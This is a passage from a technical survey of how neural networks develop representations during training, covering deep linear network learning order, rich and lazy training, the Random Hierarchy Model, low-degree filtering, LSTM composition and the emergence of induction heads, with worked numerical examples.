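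The variance a feature takes up often doesn't reflect how much a network uses it. Lampinen and colleagues found that an easy feature took up far more variance than a hard one that the network had learned equally well. This may conflict with Ziyin and colleagues' argument that alignment justifies studying a layer through its highest-variance directions, because the loss would also be most sensitive to them. If Lampinen's networks compensated with larger output weights for the hard feature, the loss would be more sensitive to that feature despite its lower variance, which is the reverse of what full alignment predicts. Measuring the gradients in such networks would test this.

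### Evidence for alignment

Ziyin and colleagues measured alignment by correlating the entries of two matrices, which gives 1 if they are proportional. In the last two layers of an image classifier, alignment passed 0.7 quite early in training and kept improving. In fully connected networks, stronger weight decay always improved it. With weak decay, H_b still matched WWᵀ and G_a still matched WᵀW while the other relations weakened, as the theory predicts.

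They also trained a transformer with 100 million weights on web text. In its attention heads, activations and gradients aligned with each other better than random matrices did, and better than the activations of different heads did. The eigenvalues of H_b scaled as the cube of those of G_b in the first layer, as the square in the second, and linearly from the third layer on, all within the predicted range. In a separate experiment on images, alignment was weaker in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones.

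These measurements don't quite match the quantities in the theory. Ziyin and colleagues subtracted the average from the activations and gradients and scaled each vector to the same length, because alignment was strongest that way in pilot experiments. They suggest that without these steps, rare outliers disturb the balance, but choosing the measure that shows the strongest effect could also make alignment look more general than it is. In one network, a plot of activation sizes against gradient sizes had three branches where the theory predicts one, and they suggest that the assumption about vector lengths had failed. They also restrict the hypothesis to fully connected layers and acknowledge that they mainly studied the end of training.

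The matrices contain no information about what a representation stands for. Every matrix would be unchanged if the first axis in the example separated French from English text instead of animals from vehicles. Under full alignment, individual features can't be identified from the matrices either, because the animal direction has the same variance as every other direction the layer uses.

### What would count against each framework

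Stecher's claim that the list is complete is hard to refute, because almost any change in representations can be redescribed as some mixture of assembly and deletion. The definitions of the individual processes are easier to test, because they require parts to exist before an assembled whole, specific representations before an abstraction, and a general parent before a differentiated child. Suppose a network began to use a dog feature, and probes and ablations at closely spaced checkpoints found no earlier feature for agents, fur or barking. This would count against the list, unless the training data could supply the dog feature ready-made. If that were allowed, no observation could count against the list.

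The Canonical Representation Hypothesis makes more definite predictions. A fully connected layer trained to a steady state, with noisy gradients and substantial weight decay, should at least approximately satisfy all six relations. Such a layer would be a counterexample if its activations and gradients stayed unaligned, or if stronger weight decay weakened their alignment.

The polynomial version is less strict and allows at least 22 combinations of relations, though Ziyin and colleagues don't yet know what determines which combination a layer ends up in. Its empirical claim is that layers usually satisfy at least one relation on each side; the exponents then follow by algebra. Positive exponents well outside the range from 1/3 to 3 would show that a layer doesn't meet this condition.

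## Differentiation from broad to fine distinctions

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) wanted to explain why children generally learn broad categories before narrow ones, and why simulated neural networks had done the same. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, they solved the learning equations of one simple kind of network exactly and showed that it first learns the distinctions that account for the most variance in its data. Broad distinctions tend to account for more variance than fine ones, so such a network tends to learn them first.

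### Four living things

A deep linear network has two or more layers of weights and no nonlinearity. With two layers, an input x produces the hidden vector h = W₁x and the output ŷ = W₂h. A single layer with the weights W₂W₁ would compute the same function, so the extra layer only changes how the network learns.

In this example, which Saxe and colleagues also simulated, the input names an item and the network has to output the item's properties.

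| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each item has its own input unit, so nothing in the input makes a canary more like a salmon than like an oak. The table is also the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs, summed over the items. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix M into modes:

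M = Σ s u vᵀ

Each mode links a pattern over items, v, to a pattern over properties, u. The singular value s is the mode's strength.

The modes follow from how many properties the items share. Each item has three properties. It shares two of them with its sibling (canary and salmon both grow and move) and one with each of the other two items. The item patterns are the eigenvectors of the table of these counts, and the singular values are the square roots of its eigenvalues. The pattern that separates animals from plants is (1, 1, −1, −1), and its eigenvalue is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3.

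### Why depth creates an order

Let c be the strength with which the first layer transmits a mode, d the strength with which the second layer does, and a = cd the strength of the mode in the whole network. Gradient descent with small steps gives

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd) and τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

where τ sets the time scale. If c and d start out equal, they stay equal, and

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor s − a is the error that remains. The factor a appears because each layer's gradient passes through the other layer, so a mode that the network barely transmits also learns very slowly. From a small start, a grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, then levels off at s. It reaches half its final strength at

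t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

where a₀ is the starting strength. In a network with one layer, the equation is τ db/dt = s − b. Strong modes then grow faster but have further to go, and the two effects cancel. With τ = 1 and a starting strength of 0.001, the half-learning times are:

| Mode | Singular value | Two layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49 | 0.69 |
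| Animals against plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15 | 0.69 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.45 | 0.69 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.45 | 0.69 |

In the two-layer network's hidden layer, each item's coordinate along a mode is √a times its entry in v. All four items therefore start close together, then the animals separate from the plants, and finally the canary separates from the salmon and the oak from the rose. The canary keeps its animal component as it gains a component of its own, much as in Stecher's differentiation.

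### Flying salmon

For part of training, the network predicts that salmon can fly. The next table shows the percentage of each mode that the network has learned and how strongly it predicts "flies" for the salmon.

| Time | Shared by all | Animals against plants | Canary against salmon | "Salmon flies" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% | 1% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 94% | 37% | 5% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 100% | 95% | 29% | 0.34 |
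| 4 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0.13 |

One item in four flies, so the first mode contributes 0.25 to the prediction that a salmon flies when the mode is fully learned. Half of the animals fly, which adds another 0.25. The prediction returns to zero only when the network learns the mode that separates canary from salmon, which subtracts 0.5. The network makes this error even though the training data contains no flying salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's belief that worms have bones, and they prove that a one-layer network never makes them.

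Generalisation also narrows as the items separate. Suppose the network learns that canaries have a new property, with only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output changing. At time 2, it would predict the property for salmon with a strength of 0.94 and for oaks with a strength of 0.57. After training, these strengths would be 0.37 and 0.14.

### What the result assumes

As a claim about neural networks in general, the argument runs:

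1. The data are hierarchical, so broad distinctions have larger singular values than fine ones.
2. Training starts from small weights.
3. Training uses gradient descent with small steps.
4. The network learns approximately as a deep linear network does.
5. The network therefore learns broad distinctions before fine ones.

Saxe and colleagues call this order an "inevitable consequence" of deep learning on hierarchical data, but it may not occur if any of their premises is false. Their proof also assumes that inputs are uncorrelated. Photographs of dogs resemble each other before training, so the structure of the inputs can also affect the order in an image classifier.

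### When the finer distinction is stronger

The equations contain s but no measure of breadth, so the network learns a fine distinction before a broad one if the fine one explains more of the data. Giving each item more properties of its own isn't enough to produce this order. With k such properties per item, the singular values are √(k + 2) for animals against plants and √k for canary against salmon, so the broad distinction has the larger singular value for every k.

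A network can learn fine distinctions before broad ones when items in the same category have opposite values on some properties. Suppose we add two properties that are 1 for the canary, −1 for the salmon and 0 for the plants, such as living in air rather than water, and two that separate the oak from the rose in the same way. The singular value for animals against plants is still √3, but the one for canary against salmon rises from 1 to √5. The network now half-learns the fine distinction at time 1.72 and the broad one at time 2.15.

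In this four-item example, the network learns the fine distinction first exactly when a canary has less in common with a salmon than with an oak, which means the taxonomy no longer matches the similarities in the data. Saxe and colleagues show similar reversals in larger hierarchies and suggest that they could explain why people in some experiments learn middle-level categories such as "bird" before both "animal" and "robin". Their proof that broad distinctions come first uses a balanced tree, in which every category at a given level has the same number of subcategories. With real data, researchers have to compute the singular values to find the order the theory predicts.

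Some fine distinctions are too weak for the network to learn at all. For a category of K_o items that tend to share K_f features, hidden among N_o items and N_f features in total, the network's success depends on

C = SNR × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, compares how often a category's features occur inside the category with how often they occur elsewhere. If C is at most 1, the network doesn't learn the category. For example, in a dataset of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category with 40 items, 40 features and an SNR of 1 has a C of 1.26, so the network can learn it. With only 30 items, C would be 0.95, and the network wouldn't learn the category.

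### Lazy and rich training

Large starting weights can remove the order altogether. Take the equations for c and d again, and suppose that c starts at 10 and d at 0. The second layer then only has to grow to about s/10, while c changes by less than 0.1 per cent. The mode's strength approximately follows

τ da/dt = 100(s − a)

This equation is the same as the one-layer network's, except that learning is 100 times faster. The network half-learns every mode at about time 0.007, and its hidden representations, which depend on c, hardly change. Researchers call this lazy training. In rich training, which is more likely when the starting weights are small, the hidden representations change substantially.

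The starting weights also affect which representations a network ends up with. When Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks from small random weights, individual neurons differed between the two networks, but the patterns of similarity between items were almost identical. Pairs that started from large weights learned the same outputs but ended with different patterns of similarity, because their hidden layers still partly reflected the random starting weights.

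Rich training can also help networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. In *Task Representational Dynamics for Compositional Generalization During Context-Dependent Cognitive Tasks*, Chakravarthula, Cole and Ito (2026) trained recurrent networks on a task designed for people. Each instruction in the task combines a logical rule, a sensory rule and a motor rule, with four options for each, which makes 64 combinations (*Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, 2022). Varying the starting weights produced networks whose generalisation performance ranged from 38 to 90 per cent. Networks with small starting weights could handle combinations absent from training. They also changed which features they represented as a trial went on, while networks with large starting weights did not. The experiment is good evidence that the starting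 weights matter beyond linear networks, but it didn't test whether rich networks learn broad distinctions first.

"Rich" also covers several different kinds of change, as Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*. They study the cloud of activation vectors that a network produces for each class, such as all its vectors for dogs. Their measure, capacity, is high if a linear classifier can still separate the clouds after a random projection into few dimensions. It is approximately

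α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D

where R is the radius of a typical cloud relative to its centre's distance from the origin, and D is the cloud's effective dimension. Clouds with R = 1 and D = 4 have a capacity of 0.5, and so do clouds with R = 2 and D = 2.5. Two networks can therefore separate the classes equally well with quite different representations.

In one study, recurrent networks with different starting weights reached about the same capacity, but some started with higher capacity and so changed less. The representations in networks that changed more ended up forming larger clouds of lower dimension. How much a network changes is therefore a poor guide to how well its final representations separate the classes.

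Richer training isn't always better. Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then fitted linear probes to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a related dataset. As training became richer, the probes' accuracy first rose and then fell sharply, even though accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving. One possible reason is that the richest training discards distinctions the ten labels don't require. If so, some fine distinctions never develop in these networks, however long they train.

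### Other learning rules

Gradient descent is only one way to train a network, and brains may learn differently. In *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020) trained two-layer linear networks with learning rules that differed in the strength of feedback from the output layer to the hidden layer and in the amount of Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Gradient descent is the rule with both set to zero. The networks learned 15 properties of eight items, and each item again had its own input unit.

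The network learned broad distinctions first under gradient descent and a range of similar learning rules, but not under rules with strong Hebbian learning or strong negative feedback. One negative-feedback rule resembles predictive coding, a theory in which higher layers of the brain suppress activity they can predict. With this rule, the network learned every level of distinction except the finest at about the same time.

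Strongly Hebbian networks learned quickly, rather like one-layer networks, and their hidden layers didn't reflect the hierarchy. This is partly because Hebbian learning picks up patterns in the input, and these inputs had none. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that Hebbian learning could produce the broad-to-fine order if the inputs were hierarchical too. Many of the rules brought the training error to zero, so one can't infer the order of learning from a network's final performance. One unusual rule, with positive feedback and a little anti-Hebbian learning (which weakens connections between co-active neurons), prioritized fine distinctions such as oak versus pine.

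The experiment didn't include Adam, whose rescaled steps might reduce the difference in speed between strong and weak modes.

### From linear networks to real ones

Some evidence suggests that nonlinear networks follow the same order. Saxe and colleagues compare their theory with an older simulation of a nonlinear network, which first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

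Larger networks also learn in steps. AIhub's *on the stepwise nature of self supervised learning* (2023) describes a linear model of self-supervised learning, in which a network trains without labels. The model learns the strongest directions in its data in a series of steps, and similar steps appeared in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. However, this argument uses a different kind of linearity from that of deep linear networks, which are linear in their inputs but not in their weights. It uses a theory of very wide networks, which behave almost linearly in their weights even if they are nonlinear in their inputs. Neither kind of linearity implies the other, so the agreement is suggestive at best.

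In the conference abstract *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) examined the order of development directly. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and found the principal components of the finished network's activations, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much variance they explain. They then projected the activations from every earlier epoch (one pass through the training data) onto these directions. The components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one epoch. Components with less variance developed gradually, and some didn't settle until the last epochs. Individual neurons showed no such order, as the linear theory would suggest, since its modes are generally spread across many neurons.

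But this method can make weak components seem to develop later than they do. Suppose a network has learned a strong feature with a variance of 100 and a weak one with a variance of 1, and their directions will still rotate by about 6 degrees (0.1 radians) before training ends. Projecting onto the strong feature's final direction recovers it almost perfectly. Projecting onto the weak feature's final direction gives a variance of about 2, half of which comes from the strong feature. The weak feature would look half-formed even though the network had learned it completely. Weak components may well develop later too, but the projection exaggerates the difference. The components also don't necessarily correspond to categories, since a direction with high variance could separate animals from vehicles or just bright pictures from dark ones.

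### Hypernyms in image classifiers

In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained four kinds of image classifier on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet without giving them any hypernyms (more general terms, as "dog" is for "bulldog"). After each epoch, they replaced each predicted class with one of three superclasses from WordNet: artefacts (522 classes), animals (398) and others (80). If a network classified a bulldog as a tabby cat, the class was wrong but the superclass, animals, was right.

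Choosing among three options is easier than choosing among 1,000, so the researchers made the comparison fairer by creating three random superclasses of the same sizes, which mixed animals and artefacts. They then measured how long each kind of accuracy took to reach 95 per cent of its own maximum.

| ResNet-50 | Final accuracy | Epochs to reach 95% of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet superclasses | 97.7% | 6 |
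| Random superclasses | 87.6% | 64 |

The other networks also learned the WordNet superclasses faster. Narrower superclasses generally took longer to learn than broad ones, as the theory predicts. The same bias appeared in a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and in a language model that learned to classify short texts. But the language model had already been trained on other text, so that result doesn't show how its representations first formed.

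The random control rules out the explanation that three-way choices are easier. It doesn't show that the network has a separate animal feature that forms before its features for dogs and cats. A network with no broad features could produce the same pattern by gradually learning to recognise every breed. Halfway through training, it would confuse tabby cats with Siamese cats far more often than with lorries, because the cats look alike. Its answers would therefore be right about "animal" long before they were right about the breed.

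Malashin and colleagues also compared distances between classes in the network's activations with distances in WordNet, which is better evidence about representations. In the later layers, the correlation rose rapidly in the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. The decline fits neural collapse, which leaves all the classes equally distinct, but not the linear theory, in which the broad modes stay at full strength once learned. The researchers also tested whether broad categories come first because the early layers can recognise them or because they depend less on fine detail in the image, but neither explanation held up.

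The training objective also seems to matter. In *Learning trajectories of deep neural networks during self-supervised visual representation learning*, Tousi, Kim and Mur (2024) trained ten copies of ResNet-50 by contrastive learning, a self-supervised method that pushes the representations of different images apart, and tested them on 96 images after every epoch. They report that differences within the categories they examined, faces and animals, emerged at the same time as differences between those categories and other images.

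The linear theory suggests a reason. If each of the four living things had only its own property, all the singular values would be 1 and the network would learn every distinction at once. An objective that treats each image as its own class is a little like that. On the other hand, the representations changed most in the first few epochs, and tests an epoch apart could miss an order that played out within the first one. (Some studies of language models report development in the opposite direction, from specific to general features.)

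### Order without dependence

In the linear theory, a network learns each distinction independently, so it does not have to learn "animal" before it can learn "bird". The equation for canary against salmon contains only that mode's own strength and singular value, so it does not depend on whether the network has learned to separate animals from plants. If we delete "moves" and "has roots" from the table, the singular value for animals against plants falls from √3 to 1. The network then learns that distinction later, at 3.45, but still takes exactly as long to learn the one between canary and salmon.

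This independence is exact only if the starting weights don't mix the modes. Small random weights mix them slightly, though the effect fades during training. In a nonlinear network, fine distinctions could depend on broad ones, for example if a unit that detects beaks received input only when an animal detector was active. The order in which superclasses and classes become accurate can't distinguish such a network from one whose distinctions form at different speeds, and neither can the order in which principal components develop. As with AGENT and DOG, telling the two apart would require disrupting the broad categories during training.

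## Assembly of complex features from simpler ones

Assembly means that a network builds a later feature out of earlier ones, as an image classifier might build a car detector from detectors for windows and wheels. This is a stronger claim than saying that the network learns one feature after another. In the deep linear theory, for example, a network can learn "bird" after "animal" without using "animal" to do it.

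### Evidence for assembly

To show that a network assembled a complex feature from a simpler one, such as a car detector from a wheel detector, researchers need evidence that the wheel detector carried usable information before the car detector did, that the weights connect the two, and that removing the wheel detector makes the car detector fail.

None of these observations alone shows that the car detector was built from the wheel detector. The wheel detector might have formed first only because wheels are more common in the training images. The connection between the two might have formed late, after the car detector was already working from other inputs, such as roads in the background. Ablating the wheel detector in the finished network doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the car detector uses the wheel detector after training.

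As with AGENT and DOG, a better test is to suppress the earlier feature during training. Any interference can slow training, so the test needs a control that suppresses an unrelated feature of similar strength. If a car detector still forms at the usual time when the wheel detector is suppressed, it may still depend on wheel detection, because the network may have built a second wheel detector elsewhere.

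### The Random Hierarchy Model

Photographs don't come with a list of their parts, which makes it hard to check whether a network has found them. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, therefore used artificial data with known parts. Their Random Hierarchy Model generates each example from its class label, using a small grammar with randomly chosen rules. Here is a grammar with two classes and two levels:

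| Symbol | Expands to |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | AB or CA |
| Class 2 | AC or BA |
| A | ab or ca |
| B | bb or ac |
| C | ba or cb |

To make an example of class 1, we pick one of its expansions, say AB, then expand A into ab and B into bb, which gives abbb. The network receives this string and its class, but never the capital letters.

Expansions of the same symbol are interchangeable, so replacing ab with ca gives cabb, which is also in class 1. Cagnetta and colleagues call such expansions synonyms. A network that had learned the synonyms could reduce four letters to two symbols, and then two symbols to a class. It can't identify synonyms by shared constituents, such as the backbone shared by DOG and CAT, because ab and ca differ in both positions.

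In general, there are n_c classes, L levels and m expansions for each symbol. Networks with more than L layers learned the task from about

P* ≈ n_c m^L

examples, where learning it meant a test error below a tenth of the error from guessing. The formula is a scaling law for large m, so its values are rough. With eight classes, eight expansions per symbol, eight symbols at each level and two symbols in each expansion, it gives:

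| Levels | Letters per example | Possible examples | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |

Two-layer networks did much worse, needing a number of training examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. Deep networks in the lazy regime also needed exponentially more examples as the input grew longer, so depth helped only when the hidden representations could change.

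Cagnetta and colleagues also apply the formula to CIFAR-10. For ten classes, three levels and 5 to 15 expansions, it gives between 1,250 and 33,750 images, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But the numbers of levels and expansions are guesses, and the range is so wide that the match is only weak evidence for the formula.

### How labels reveal the groups

The network can find synonyms by their correlation with the label. In the small grammar, the first pair of letters is related to the class like this:

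| First pair | Hidden symbol | Examples in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ab or ca | A | 50% |
| bb or ac | B | 0% |
| ba or cb | C | 100% |

Synonyms have the same percentage and pairs from different symbols have different percentages, so someone who had never seen the grammar could recover the groups by counting.

Gradient descent does something similar. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a simplified network with a separate input unit for every pair. The first gradient step changes a hidden unit's response to a pair by an amount that depends only on how often the pair occurs in each class. With enough data, synonyms therefore receive the same correction from the labels and move together. Input overlap doesn't contribute, because the inner product of their inputs is zero and a step on ab alone wouldn't change the response to ca.

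The sample requirement follows from comparing this signal with the noise of a finite sample. In the three-level case with eight of everything, there are 8³ = 512 ways to get from a class to a pair in a given position. There are 64 possible pairs, so each can be reached in about eight ways. Because the rules are random, this number varies by about √8 ≈ 2.8, or 35 per cent, and this variation is the signal that distinguishes one group from another. A sample of P examples contains about P/512 with any given class and pair. With 4,096 examples, that count is also about eight, so the sampling noise is also 35 per cent and the signal starts to be detectable. With only 512 examples, the noise would be 100 per cent.

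After the network has grouped the lowest-level pairs, the remaining task has one fewer level, and the same argument applies to the symbols it has just found.

To test whether the correlations are necessary, Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that made every pair equally common in every class. The data were still hierarchical, but deep networks generally stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible examples. So for the networks to learn these tasks, the parts had to be informative about the label before the network combined them.

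### Longer contexts with more data

In language modeling, the next token can play the role of a class label. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes how networks learn to predict the last token of a string generated by the Random Hierarchy Model. As the training set grows, the networks improve in steps, each adding one more level of the tree above that token. If every symbol expands into two, the successive steps cover windows of two, four and eight tokens, including the one to be predicted.

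Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, extend the argument to real text. Correlations between tokens weaken with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β), while the sampling noise falls as P^(−1/2) with the number of training tokens P. The longest distance at which a model can use the correlations is where the two are equal:

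n* ≈ P^(1/(2β))

If β were 1, four times as much data would double the usable context. Uncertainty about the next token falls as a power of context length, with exponent γ, so the theory predicts the reducible part of the loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)). The prediction matched the measured loss curves for two kinds of transformer on short stories and Wikipedia articles. The test isn't quite independent of the models, because counting long contexts directly is infeasible, so the researchers had to estimate γ from the losses of their best-trained models.

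Both results concern the order in which networks learn patterns as the amount of data increases. A network that learned short-range and long-range patterns separately could show the same order if the long-range ones were harder to detect.

### Neural low-degree filtering

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a more general account of what each layer picks out. Let z be the current activation vector and y the label, say 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. Besides the direction most correlated with the label, a layer selects the directions v, of length one, that maximise

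|E[y (vᵀz)²]|

The features are eigenvectors of the matrix E[y zzᵀ]. A layer keeps the strongest few and passes them through random weights and a nonlinearity, and the next layer repeats the search on the result.

Suppose two inputs are each 1 or −1, and the label is 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Neither input alone is correlated with the label. But with v = (1, 1)/√2, the squared feature (v·x)² is 2 when the inputs match and 0 when they don't, so the first layer selects it. The second layer can then combine this feature with others, so a rule that is complicated in terms of the inputs can become simple in terms of the features already selected.

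Such a sequence can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. For an artificial two-level task with 100 input dimensions, ignoring constant factors, the method needs about 100^2.5 (100,000) examples, while a method with fixed features would need at least 100^4 (100 million) to do better than guessing.

The theory describes a simplified limit of gradient descent in which the weights start out vanishingly small, each layer's weights are much smaller than those of the layer below, and the layers train one at a time. In this limit, neurons barely affect each other, and higher layers don't influence lower ones. The theory therefore assumes the bottom-up order and can't count as evidence for it.

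Dandi and colleagues' main prediction is that a feature becomes learnable when its correlation with the label exceeds the sampling noise. This noise is at most roughly proportional to √(D/n), where n is the number of examples and D is the effective number of competing directions. If D stays the same, a feature with a quarter of the correlation would need about 16 times as many examples. They tested this on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles by comparing the directions found from small samples with those found from 60,000 images. The agreement rose sharply near the predicted sample sizes. But both sets of directions came from the filtering method, so the test checks the noise estimate and doesn't show when features form in an ordinary network.

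The theory matches ordinary training less well. In a four-layer network trained by gradient descent, the overlap with the selected features grew at first, then levelled off or fell. Networks can also learn rules that give the first layer no signal. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks that learned whether the sum of four digits was odd, although no single digit or pair of digits is correlated with the answer. The theory seems to describe early feature learning reasonably well, and convolutional layers built with it produce familiar colour and edge filters, but it misses much of what happens later.

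### Whether lower layers must settle first

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, prove that a convolutional network can learn the Random Hierarchy Model one layer at a time, from roughly m^L examples. The proof relies on three conditions:

1. The label is correlated with the lower-level parts.
2. A layer trained alone doesn't overfit to aspects of the task that higher layers should handle.
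3. The features it learns are ones that higher layers can use.

These features needn't be the grammar's own symbols, since the labels don't fully determine those symbols. Ren and colleagues present the conditions as sufficient but don't claim they are necessary. The proof shows that bottom-up training can work, but in practice people usually train all the layers at once.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained all layers together on a three-level grammar. They swapped synonyms at each level and measured how far the activations moved, relative to the distance between unrelated inputs. Layers 2 and above became insensitive to swaps at the lowest level, and layers 3 and above to swaps at the next level. These invariances all appeared at the same training set size.

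Each measurement comes from a finished network, and the horizontal axis is the amount of data, so the result doesn't show the order in which a network learns the levels during training. A strictly bottom-up learner would give the same result, because the lowest level is the bottleneck. Grouping the lowest pairs takes about 4,096 examples, and the two-level task that remains needs only 512.

In deep linear networks, layers that start out equally strong grow together. The second layer needs some signal from the first, but it starts growing long before the first reaches its final strength.

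In some tasks, lower layers can't settle before higher layers train. Allen-Zhu and Li, cited by Ren and colleagues, describe a task where training one layer at a time fails. A lower layer trained alone makes errors that disappear only when the higher layers train with it. This process is called backward feature correction. Dandi and colleagues' theory leaves it out, which may be one reason the theory matches ordinary training only temporarily. So a lower-level feature has to be good enough for the network to build on, but it can keep changing as the network does so.

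### Long-range rules and familiar phrases

Saphra and Lopez (2020, *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*) looked for evidence that complex features are assembled from simpler ones in LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that was standard for language before transformers. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time, updating a single hidden vector after each. To learn that "either" predicts a later "or", it has to carry information across the words in between.

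The experiment used an artificial version of this rule, in which an opening symbol, a phrase of random tokens and a closing symbol always occur together. The rule occurred 1,000 times, with 100 different phrases. In one training corpus, the phrases appeared only inside the rule. In the other, each phrase also appeared 1,000 times elsewhere, so the network could learn it independently.

Networks trained with familiar phrases learned to predict the closing symbol sooner. But they failed when the researchers put new random phrases inside the rule, while networks trained with unfamiliar phrases could still apply it.

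The speed alone doesn't show that the networks were using the phrases as building blocks. An unfamiliar phrase produces large prediction errors, and the gradients from these can drown out the signal that has to travel back from the closing symbol to the opening one. Saphra and Lopez therefore also measured how much the opening symbol (A) and the phrase (B) interact in the hidden vector:

‖h_AB − (h_A + h_B)‖ / ‖h_AB‖

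Here h_A and h_B are the estimated contributions of each by itself, and h_AB is their joint contribution. If h_A = (1, 0), h_B = (0, 1) and h_AB = (1, 1), the two contributions add and the measure is 0. If h_AB is (2, 1) instead, the measure is 0.45. The interaction was much stronger with familiar phrases and grew during training. The networks' confidence in the closing symbol also rose with each token of a familiar phrase, even though these phrases alone were worse predictors of the closing symbol because they so often occurred without it.

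This is good evidence that the networks combined the opening symbol with the phrase, and the phrases were frequent enough to learn first. It doesn't show that the networks needed to do this, because those without familiar phrases also learned the rule, and in a more useful form. The corpus with familiar phrases was also far more predictable overall, so familiarity wasn't the only difference between the two corpora. For phrases of eight tokens, the extra repetitions came to 800,000 tokens, compared with a million in the basic corpus.

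*Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models* (Saphra, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, also reports that LSTMs represent simple properties of words long before they represent anything about the document the words came from. This order fits the idea that networks assemble complex features from simpler ones, but it could also arise without assembly, because local patterns are more frequent and more consistent than long-range ones.

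### Induction heads

Induction heads are a clearer case of one component depending on another. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern: if A was followed by B earlier in the text, it makes B more likely after the next A. Take a text that mentions "Dr Okafor" and later reaches "Dr" again, and treat each word as one token. The usual mechanism has three steps:

1. At "Okafor", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to "Dr" and adds information about it to the vector for "Okafor".
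2. At the second "Dr", the induction head puts a large attention weight on the position marked as coming after "Dr".
3. It copies information from that position, which raises the logit of "Okafor".

Without the first step, the vector for "Okafor" would contain no record of the word before it, and the induction head would have nothing to match.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) reports induction heads in models of many sizes. They form in the last layer of small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of models with 24 or 40 layers. They need input from an earlier layer but don't have to be late in the network.

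Models with a single attention layer can't do this task unless their activation vectors are exponentially larger. This result meets the dependence criterion crudely, since it removes the whole layer that would hold the previous-token head. It shows what the finished mechanism needs, but not that the previous-token head has to form first. That head and the one that depends on it could instead strengthen together, like the two layers of a linear network.

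A later component doesn't necessarily form as soon as the earlier ones it depends on are available. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a two-layer transformer with two previous-token heads in its first layer and two induction heads in its second. One induction head formed several thousand steps after the other. If the first was already working, the information both needed was presumably available, so something else must have delayed the second.

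Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, show that the timing is nevertheless quite regular. They detected induction heads by repeating a random sequence and measuring how much attention each head paid to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. The number of training tokens at which these heads emerged was about

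N ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C their length in tokens. Model size made no significant difference. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 training steps. With 64 sequences, it gives 110 million tokens but only 1,700 steps. The predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.986, for models with 50 million to 7 billion weights.

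For Pythia, which trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the formula gives about step 390. The nearest public checkpoints are at steps 256 and 512. If previous-token heads formed 100 steps before induction heads, both could easily form between those two checkpoints, and nobody could tell from the checkpoints which came first.

Induction heads form only if the training text also rewards copying. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on text in which they controlled how often the first token of an earlier pair recurred and how often the second token then followed it. Induction heads formed when the first token recurred at 10 per cent of positions and the second followed 90 per cent of the time, but not when these percentages were swapped, even though the text contained just as many repeated pairs.

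Another of their experiments hints that induction heads are assembled from simpler parts during training. Some models were trained on artificial languages in which each token was independent of the one before it, apart from added repetitions. By the attention measure, induction heads never formed in these models, even when repetition was very frequent and reliable. One possible explanation is that previous-token heads, which induction heads need, are useful by themselves in ordinary text, where each word helps to predict the next, but not in these languages. The network might then never develop them. This is only a guess, since other measures showed some copying behaviour in a few of these models. Researchers could test it by blocking previous-token heads during training on ordinary text and checking whether induction heads still form.

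## Abstraction from specific to general features

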